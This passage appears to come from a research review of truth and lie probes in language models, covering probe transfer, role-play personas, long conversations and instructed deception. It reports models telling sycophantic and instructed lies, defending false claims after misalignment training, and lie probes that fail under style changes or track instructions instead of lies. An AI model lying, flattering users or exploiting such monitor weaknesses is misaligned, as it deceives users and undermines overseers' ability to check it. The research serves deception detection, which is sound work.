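The tests on mixed data are stronger evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on that dataset. A more complex classifier made of 16 small neural networks did no better. They also used labelled examples from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six datasets' probe directions, but this sum also did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe.

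These failures also make thresholds unreliable. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter method of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

Some of the disagreement with Bao and colleagues may come from the data used. A probe trained on a model's own answers can partly rely on how hard each question is, and the signs of a hard question may differ between mathematics and trivia. If so, these probes fail on new subjects partly because they learned to detect difficulty rather than truth. Probes can also fail within one subject when the test statements need more steps than the training statements, as Poulis and colleagues found for counting.

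### Changes of wording

A probe may fail on reworded statements because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model itself separates true from false less clearly when statements are reworded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They then trained new probes on the altered statements and tested them on statements altered in the same way, so the experiment does not test whether a probe transfers to unfamiliar wording.

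On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96 before the text was altered. The AUROCs fell as the altered text became harder for the model to predict. The same happened on the other three datasets, and the decline was about as fast for exam questions that the model normally answered correctly.

Larger models were not more robust. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to each model's AUROC as the text became less predictable. A slope of 0 would mean no decline. The slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, and −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B.

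Translation damaged the signal even though the translated text was no harder to predict. Negation did not damage it, which supports the explanation that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on negated sentences because of its training data.

Most of these changes are artificial. Heavy typos can make a name unrecognisable and machine translation can introduce errors, so part of the decline may come from lost information rather than from fragile knowledge. The results still matter for anyone using a probe on untidy text, because retraining the probe on similar text may not fully restore its accuracy.

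### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own text

Azaria and Mitchell's false statements include easy ones, such as a claim that zebras fly. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* describes a harder version of the dataset, with false statements chosen to be plausible to the model and without facts that the model probably hadn't learned. In the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, probes trained on the original statements were 83% accurate on statements of that kind but 74% accurate on the new ones. The drop was largest for statements about animals, from 79% to 58%.

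Training on plausible falsehoods raised the average on the new statements from 74% to 77% in that layer but did not help in the other four layers tested, so the advice to train on plausible falsehoods still has little experimental support.

The same researchers repeated one of Azaria and Mitchell's transfer tests, in which probes trained on template statements judged 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. The probes' ranking of the sentences transferred better than their threshold. In the last layer, the AUROC was 0.77, but accuracy was only 64% with a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to about 0.89, chosen using labelled examples, increased accuracy to 73%.

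They then built a dataset from the models' own answers to trivia questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept only questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The researchers trained probes on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites and tested them on the remaining site. Accuracy was between 56% and 59% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the layer, and no better for OPT-6.7b.

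This test is severe because every question has roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, so the probe cannot gain anything by recognising hard questions. The selection also leaves only facts the model is unsure about, for which its activations may contain little information about truth. The low scores are a reason for caution about probing uncertain answers, but they don't show how a probe would do on all the answers a model gives. Both models are also old.

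### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues wanted to know why some transfer tests succeed and others fail. They collected true and false examples of five kinds:

| Kind | True example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
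| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. |

The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements, half of them true, for each kind of truth except the ethical one, and the researchers removed poor statements by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset.

They added two datasets of lies. To collect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to please the user, they asked it science and mathematics questions, first alone and then with the biography of an expert who was confident of a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the expert preferred a different answer and the model switched to it. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, in which the expert prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart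 by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model, lied in this way on 8.5% of the questions, though in some of these cases it may have changed its belief rather than lied.

The other dataset has the instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues reverse its labels, counting true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

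Logistic regression probes trained on layer 33, using the average activation over the response, each had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own dataset. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's datasets. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer between types of lie is also often poor, and sometimes below chance.

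The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The reversed labels may explain this, since a probe that learned to treat true statements as lies would tend to misclassify ordinary statements.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has general truth directions that training on a single dataset misses. They propose a spectrum in which some directions work for every kind of truth, some for several kinds and some for only one.

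However, the pooled probe must be using something about the context as well as the truth of the statement, so it is not literally a truth probe. To do well on the expectation-inverted set, it has to score true statements as lies, while elsewhere it has to score false statements as lies.

### Why nearly perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They replaced it with a version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

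cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, so that the numbers vary equally and are uncorrelated, this is the ordinary cosine.

Suppose activations have three numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100, 1 and 1. Three probes have these directions:

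a = (1, 5, 0)

b = (1, 0, 5)

c = (−1, 5, 0)

The ordinary cosine between a and b is 1/26, or about 0.04, so they are almost at right angles. But the first number varies far more than the others and has a large effect on both probes' scores, so their weighted cosine is 100/125 = 0.8. For a and c, the ordinary cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92, but the weighted one is (−100 + 25)/125 = −0.6, so they tend to rank examples in opposite orders even though they point in similar directions.

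Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This weakens arguments, including one by Azizian and colleagues, that low cosines are evidence of separate truth directions. It does not affect their finding that probes failed on a dataset left out of training.

The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test dataset ranks its examples almost perfectly, so another probe with closely correlated scores should also rank them well. Calculating the weighted cosine requires the probe trained on the test dataset, and therefore labels for that dataset, so researchers can't use it to predict poor transfer to a subject that has no labels.

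### How post-training changes transfer to sycophancy

A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models by training probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and testing those probes on sycophantic lies.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
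| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

These probes were fitted with a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, which may be why the chat scores are slightly above 0.55. In two Qwen models, the probes' directions moved apart after post-training only when the stronger penalty was used, so the result partly depends on how the probe is fitted.

Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other forms of untruth, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other.

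Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that sycophancy and ordinary falsehoods have more in common. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the attention heads most involved in one were also among those most involved in the other. Probes restricted to the shared part of the activations transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model. Pandey notes that the same heads can write information in different directions for different tasks, so two dissimilar directions don't imply separate mechanisms.

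The experiments also used activations from different positions. Pandey took them from the end of the prompt, after the user had stated a right or wrong opinion but before the model replied, whereas Ying and colleagues took them from the reply. A model could represent the user's error in a form that an ordinary truth probe detects, and then represent its own agreement differently.

### Removing truth directions and steering with them

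To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and removed what it had found. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the removal step is

h' = h − (v·h)v

After this step, every activation scores zero along v, so the next probe has to find a different direction. They first trained on all the datasets together, which produced five orthogonal directions that all worked broadly. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model conceals insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets. Finally, they trained on one dataset at a time, and most of the resulting directions worked on the dataset they were trained on but were near chance on the others.

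In another experiment, the researchers erased all the information that a linear probe could use for one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the altered activations. Each new probe still worked perfectly on the dataset it was trained on, unless that dataset covered the erased kind. The probes transferred to some other kinds of truth but not to others, depending on which kind had been erased. This suggests that some directions are shared by several kinds of truth but not all.

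The evidence is weaker for directions specific to one kind of truth than for shared directions. A direction that works on only one dataset could represent a special kind of truth or a quirk of how Gemini or the researchers wrote those statements. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may contain such quirks.

They also tested whether the directions could steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how much steering changed

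log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05. The effects were larger when the model already strongly preferred the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and very small when it preferred the wrong one. Steering therefore mostly changed the model's confidence without correcting its errors.

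The general direction made both answers more likely, but it increased the wrong answer's likelihood more. Ying and colleagues suggest that it mixes factual truth with features of sycophancy, which are unhelpful on a test of factual knowledge. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Most of the specific directions came from factual datasets, so they matched the test well. They steered better on factual questions, but a general direction might still do better on a mixture of tasks.

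### What counts as a general direction

When a probe fails to transfer to new data, another direction might still work on both the original and new data. For example, Bürger and colleagues' general direction t_G worked on negated statements, where a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed.

A probe trained on several subjects pooled together can also work on all of them without having found a general truth direction. Suppose that truth changes only the first number in an activation for statements about cities, only the second for chemistry and only the third for law, while the other two numbers stay at zero. A probe trained on cities has the direction (1, 0, 0) and is at chance on chemistry. Training on both cities and chemistry gives (1, 1, 0), which works on both. This direction is the sum of two separate truth directions, and it is still at chance on law.

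Azizian and colleagues' own results fit this picture. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did nearly as well as the seven specialised probes, and adding the specialised directions together worked about as well. They interpret this as evidence for separate directions, since overlapping directions should have interfered with each other when added. Ying and colleagues would call the pooled direction general because it works on every dataset. The two groups agree more about what probes can do than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly on whether a direction that works on every dataset it was trained on should be called general.

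The relevant test for using a probe on new material is to leave a whole kind of case out of training and test the probe on it. Liu and colleagues found moderate accuracy on new types of task in this test, while Azizian and colleagues found large drops. The result depends on how different the omitted kind is from the rest. If Ying and colleagues had trained on four of their five kinds of truth and tested only on the fifth, they would probably have seen excellent transfer, but the same probe would still have had close to chance accuracy on sycophantic lies.

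## Reading a probe during role-play and long conversations

Transfer tests change the statement that a probe reads, but the text around a statement can also change, as in a long chat or a scene in which the model plays a character. If a false statement's score rises there, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model has changed its belief, the model is representing what is true for the character, or the probe has stopped working in that context.

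### How earlier text changes a score

Some of this sensitivity is appropriate. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues tested several probes, on models that are now old, by putting a premise before the sentence being judged. For example, if a picture shows four children playing in water, the children are more likely to be wet. On school science questions in Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave the tested sentences an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how likely the sentence is, given the text so far, than to a measure of whether it is true.

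But irrelevant text moved the same probe about as far. An unrelated premise changed the probability 0.90 times as much as a relevant one, in either direction, and a string of random characters changed it 1.04 times as much. A probe trained on text that included premises did better, with ratios of 0.58 and 0.52. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, relevant context usually changed the truth directions in the final layer more than random context did.

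Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of a supporting premise toward "false" in Llama-2-13B, which lowered the probability of the sentence it supported by up to about 10 percentage points. The model therefore seems to use the premise's position on the truth direction when it evaluates what follows. In OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive in its later layers to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even if it would otherwise represent them as false.

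### Testing a model that plays Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black ask whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that person's mistakes as true. Historical figures suit this question because we know roughly what they believed, and the model knows which of those beliefs were wrong. The researchers used 15 personas, of which ten were real people and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they generated 120 statements in each of four main classes:

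| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both are false today and they cover similar topics, so a probe that tracks only present-day truth should give both low scores, whatever character the model plays. If playing Darwin raises the score for the aether but not for the Sun orbiting the Earth, the change matches what Darwin would accept. A comparison between the aether and continental drift would be harder to interpret, because they differ both in whether they are true today and in whether Darwin would accept them.

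The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B its personas in four ways. The first and simplest was a system prompt that described the person. The second was to put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life into the conversation without giving the person's name. In the third, persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. In the fourth, open character training, they trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character.

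For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice. This kind of narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The resulting Llama model did so in 6% of its replies to open-ended questions.

To compare probes across models, the researchers used a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also tested each model's behaviour by writing a false claim into its own turn. In the challenge test, the user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For the persona models, the table gives results for era-believed claims. For the misaligned model, the probe column covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the other columns cover 13 kinds of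 false claims.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.20, relative to era-false claims | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the models said but barely changed the probe's readings. The models gave in-character answers to 98% of questions about their identity, yet they usually backed down when challenged about the character's false beliefs. The fine-tuned Darwin, for instance, withdrew the claim about the aether but stayed in character, explaining that physics was outside Darwin's competence. The same models defended 65% of era-true claims and only 0.5% of era-false ones, so a general habit of giving in does not explain why they defended so few era-believed claims.

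Misalignment training changed both the probe's readings and the model's behaviour. Character training changed the readings less, but the resulting model behaved much like the misaligned one. After character training, Llama's rate of denying modern truths that the character would have rejected was 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's.

These comparisons use different false claims for the persona and misaligned models, so the gap in probe scores may partly reflect the claims. The amount of training does not explain the gap, which remained when the researchers trained an Ada Lovelace persona and a misaligned Llama on 7,049 examples each with the same settings. The probe score rose by 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned one. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its claims, and the misaligned one defended 46%. With 4,000 examples and the smaller Qwen 3 8B, however,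 the probe score barely changed for either model, although the misaligned one still defended far more of its claims.

Defending a claim does not reliably show that a model believes it, either. Besides the claims that the probe scored as more true, the misaligned models often defended false claims about ordinary facts, such as simple geography, whose probe scores had hardly changed. The misaligned Llama defended only 35% of the true statements it had made, so the models were not simply refusing to back down from everything they said.

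### Plausibility, chat format and retraining

One caveat in the paper is that the probe may track plausibility instead of belief. It was trained on simple facts, whereas era-believed statements are falsehoods that many educated people once found convincing. Before the model took on any persona, though, the probe scored era-believed statements about the same as era-false ones. If it favoured plausible falsehoods, it should have scored the era-believed ones higher from the start. This doesn't rule out that a persona makes those statements more plausible in context.

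A chat template shifts the scores of a probe trained on plain text, so the study compares how much the scores of different classes of statement change. These relative changes are easy to misread, however. With a system prompt, the gap between era-believed and era-false statements grew by 0.86 in the probe's raw units at layer 56. But the era-believed statements did not move into the range of true ones, so the wider gap does not show that the model had begun to accept Darwin's mistakes. At layer 30, the prompt lowered the scores of era-believed statements by 0.91, era-false statements by 1.88, and simple facts that are true in any era by 2.38.

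Individual statements give the most direct evidence that the probe and the challenge test measure something in common. Persona-tuned models defended about 27% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below. But these scores come from layer 30, where the plain-text probe did no better than chance on ordinary statements in a chat, so the result needs repeating at layer 56.

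Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. At layer 56, the cosine between the original direction and the retrained one was 0.82 on average after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after misalignment training and 0.40 after character training. The researchers therefore retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model. Retraining can create an apparent change, as it did in the ally and rival game, so they also tried the original probe. For denials of historical atrocities, the rise was 0.29 with a retrained probe and 0.48 with the original one, so retraining did not create the rise.

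For character training, the effect was positive in all three measurements, but this choice changed its size almost tenfold. The rise of 0.20 fell to 0.04 with the original probe and scale. It became 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction but remeasured the average true and false scores in the trained model. The scale matters because the score is a fraction of the distance between those averages, so if training halves the distance, the same movement changes the score by twice as much.

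### Scores that reverse during a conversation

Longer conversations can have a much stronger effect than a persona prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and read its activations at the answer, once with "Yes" in the model's turn and once with "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. A negative result means the wrong answer scored higher.

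A probe, trained on questions with no earlier conversation, reversed after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model's turns contained two inverted answers. The probe may have tracked which answer the situation called for, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to its training set. The improved probe still reversed in two other conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god.

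The reversal was limited to the topic of the conversation. After the chakra conversation, the probe still worked on general facts. Gemma answered 95% of those correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras had fallen from 78% to 0%. A check that uses only general facts would have missed the problem.

Several variations suggest that the probe followed the role the model was playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker, which would be unlikely if they reflected a lasting belief. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly presented as fiction, the scores hardly moved, so false content alone was not enough to shift them. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras moved the scores much of the way back, but the probe still did not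 rank the right answers higher.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. The chakra results are easier to interpret than the consciousness results, because questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answers. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and largely absent in one with 4 billion. It is also unclear why persona prompts had so much less effect in Llama. Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed statements in the user's turn, but Sturgeon and colleagues found similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The two studies also used different models, prompts and conversation lengths.

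A probe's accuracy may also depend on the layer. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found separate truth directions for Llama-3.1-8B under instructions to be honest and instructions to lie. The two directions were almost parallel in early layers, began to diverge at around layer 9 and were nearly opposite in later ones. They also rotated apart when the model played roles such as a salesperson, with no instruction to lie. A probe trained on honest answers could therefore give a statement the right label at one layer and the opposite label at a later one. The same rotation occurred for left and right when the model had to describe where an object was from another person's viewpoint, so it is not in itself a sign of deception.

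### Following a frozen probe after the user replies

A probe can lose accuracy even when the model isn't playing a role. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then froze the probe and tracked its score after the user replied. The user either asked again, agreed, argued for a wrong answer or gave the correct one.

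In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score tracked the answer the model kept more closely than it tracked the truth. The score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. After the user argued for wrong answers, the probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

The rise in scores for repeated wrong answers could be an artifact of the probe's training. A flexible probe can learn to give near-zero scores to the particular wrong answers in its training set, which leaves those scores almost no room to fall. Tran therefore retrained the probe without the test questions. When the user asked again, the score for repeated wrong answers still rose by 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.20 on Llama-3-8B, but the pattern did not hold up on four other models. The rise is therefore a possible failure to test for, not a general property of truth probes.

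After the user tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B, asking the model whether its own answer was true worked better than the probe. The probability it gave to "true" had an AUROC of 0.85 before the user argued and 0.86 afterwards. These analyses were exploratory, since neither of Tran's preregistered hypotheses about the confidence measures was supported.

### A frozen direction that survived fine-tuning

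Some frozen probes keep working after a model changes. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic articles about why people use AI assistants. Depending on the copy, the articles said that most users want to help others, exploit others, advance their own legitimate goals or just finish a task. They had found a truth direction in the original model with the method of Bürger and colleagues, using affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish translations. They applied this direction to the copies without retraining it.

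Across 15 fine-tuned models, this direction's AUROC on 200 ordinary true and false statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But at a threshold that classified 1% of false statements as true, it recognised a median of only 50% of true statements.

The direction also detected what the models had learned. In each copy, the probe gave a higher score to the account of users in that copy's training articles than to the competing accounts. Negating the claims lowered the score for that account and raised the scores for the others, so the probe was not just responding to familiar words. It could still have been responding to plausibility, because the articles make one account more plausible and its negation less plausible.

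The models' decisions provide separate evidence. In a game with $10 to send, models trained on the articles about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Models trained on the articles about helpful users sent the person $4.30. The articles therefore affected the models' choices in a situation that the articles did not describe.

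These results don't conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues or Tran, because Kumar and colleagues tested bare statements after training, while the others tested answers within a conversation. A direction can persist after the weights change and still give misleading scores when the model plays a role. The direction also might not persist through other kinds of training, since misalignment training rotated it considerably.

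### Interpreting one false claim

Suppose a model playing Darwin says that the aether transmits light, and the probe's score for this claim rises above the usual threshold. The first step is to score known true and false statements in the same conversation. Here is an invented example in which the threshold is 0:

| | Plain text | In the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average false statement | −3 | 1 |
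| Average true statement | 3 | 7 |
| The claim about the aether | −2 | 2.2 |

The claim now scores above 0, but so does the average false statement. On a scale from the average false statement (0) to the average true one (1), the claim has moved only from (−2 + 3)/6 = 0.17 to (2.2 − 1)/6 = 0.20, so the probe still places it close to the false statements. If the probe no longer separates known true statements from known false ones at all, it doesn't work in this context and its score for the aether should be ignored. The known statements should include some about nineteenth-century science, because a probe can reverse on the topic of a conversation while still working on other topics.

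If the probe passes this check, you can combine the rescaled score with the two behavioural tests. The explanations in this table are inferences from the experiments above, and nobody has validated them as a diagnostic test.

| Probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | No | Pretence |
| Low | No | Yes | Pretence that the model drops under pressure |
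| Low | Yes | No | Pretence, with a stubborn character |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Thorough pretence, or a changed belief that the probe misses |
| High | Yes | Yes | Changed belief |
| High | No | Yes | Changed belief that gives way to pressure |
| High | Yes | No | Unclear, because stubbornness and a broken probe could produce the same pattern |
| High | No | No | Broken probe |

Persona fine-tuning mostly produced the pattern in the first row. Where the score is low but the model both defends and uses the claim, it helps to retrain the probe and measure its scale again. After character training, doing this increased the measured rise from 0.04 to a much larger value. The misaligned models' false claims about ordinary facts fit the same row, but a retrained probe still showed almost no change.

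High scores on all three measures are stronger evidence of a changed belief in a fine-tuned model than in a model that has been prompted in a conversation, because a prompted model can keep up a role across many questions. If the persona comes only from a prompt, the researcher can ask about the aether in a new chat. A correct answer shows that the model still has the knowledge and that the high score depended on the conversation. A new chat does not undo fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model needs a different test. Kumar and colleagues told their models that the models had just been trained on something false, and asked for what they actually believed. The models' estimates of why people use AI assistants still differed depending on the articles they were trained on, which is hard to explain if they were only playing a role they could drop.

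## Detecting lies told under instruction or pressure

A truth probe can detect lies only if its score still reflects what the model represents as true when the model lies, and in role-play and long conversations it may not. To detect lying more directly, researchers train a lie probe on honest and dishonest replies, hoping it will pick up whatever changes inside the model when it lies. Models seldom lie without a reason, so most of the training examples come from instructing the model to lie or pressuring it to.

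### The same statement under two instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also used. They place a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", in the model's turn twice, once with a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once with a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They collect the activations over the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't read the words that make the statement true or false. They then train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction the model received.

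This design is the reverse of the one for a truth probe:

| | Truth probe | Instruction-pair probe |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the classes | The statement | The instruction |
| What stays the same | The surrounding text | The statement |
| Label for a true statement after an instruction to deceive | True | Deceptive |

In the last row, the label records which instruction the model received, so a probe can score perfectly by recognising the instruction without detecting any lie.

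In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar found evidence of this problem. Gemma 3 models wrote their own answers to 1,000 questions, once when told to be honest and once when told to answer falsely. They didn't always obey, and 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers may have been correct. The probe detected these answers just as well as the confirmed lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models checked. It was therefore detecting the instruction, whether or not the model followed it. Such a probe might still help detect an intention to deceive, but a probe that only recognised the prompt would get the same scores.

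The perfect transfer in *Rift* has the same weakness. All the lies followed one template that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions.

### True and false answers after one prompt

A stricter test puts the honest and false answers after the same prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers, half falsehoods told in character and half correct answers from the ordinary assistant. They counted an in-character falsehood as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, because users see the same false content regardless of why the model produced it.

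They first scored earlier probes with each answer following its own prompt, then with both answers following the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier probes and their own.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
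| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly (their probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All six probes seem to work with separate prompts, but the instruction-pair probe and the "Did you lie?" probe fall below chance with a shared prompt. The two earlier probes that hardly changed were trained on data in which the prompt did not reveal the label.

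The format test shows that probes can also partly track whether an answer follows instructions. The model gets a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train models to be honest, so a lie resembles a broken rule.

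To train their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer. They used both answers to each question and labelled them by truth, so the answer that followed the prompt was always false. This is the same remedy as adding rival trials in the ally and rival game. The perfect score on the format test was expected because they designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The 0.976 on personas is better evidence because the training data contained no personas. Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the format test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

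### Changes of style

A probe that relies on features of the prompt can fail when the prompt changes in ways unrelated to lying. Kumar trained probes on plainly worded answers from Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on such answers. The models then answered in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and academic prose. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for the 4B model, 0.61 for the 12B model and 0.49, or chance, for the 27B model. Kumar suggests that the probes did worse on larger models because those models followed the style instructions more faithfully, which removed the surface cues the probes had learned.

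Adding four of the styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on the other four to 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data fully explains the collapse in the largest model. That conclusion is too strong, because the second experiment also used a different layer. On the four styles left out of training, a probe trained only on plain answers scored 0.485 at layer 27 of the 27B model, but 0.921 at layer 34. Training on varied styles added only another 0.062, so most of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer. The retrained probe may also have learned a more robust way to recognise the instruction to lie.

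Kumar also argues that no single direction represents deception. The first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes on the first five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. But a linear probe on five components combines them into one score, so it also uses a single direction in activation space. The result therefore shows only that the direction of greatest variation is not the best one for detecting lies.

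The transfer tests are a better argument. In the 27B model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.15 on lies from the MASK benchmark, and a probe trained on MASK scored 0.40 on instructed lies. Retraining the probes at the best layer for the new data did not improve transfer on average. However, as with truth probes, a different direction might work on both kinds of lies.

### Matching the probe to the type of lie

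Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, training facts, layer and rule for choosing tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROCs, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the token rule. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% of the variance.

They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the experiment's design may contribute to the result. All the training sets consisted of factual statements, and the same statements appeared under both instructions, so changing the facts was unlikely to affect the probe.

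Next, they wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and overt lying, along with other wordings of the general instruction to deceive. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction to deceive | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

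The largest gain was on a MASK dataset about known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure.

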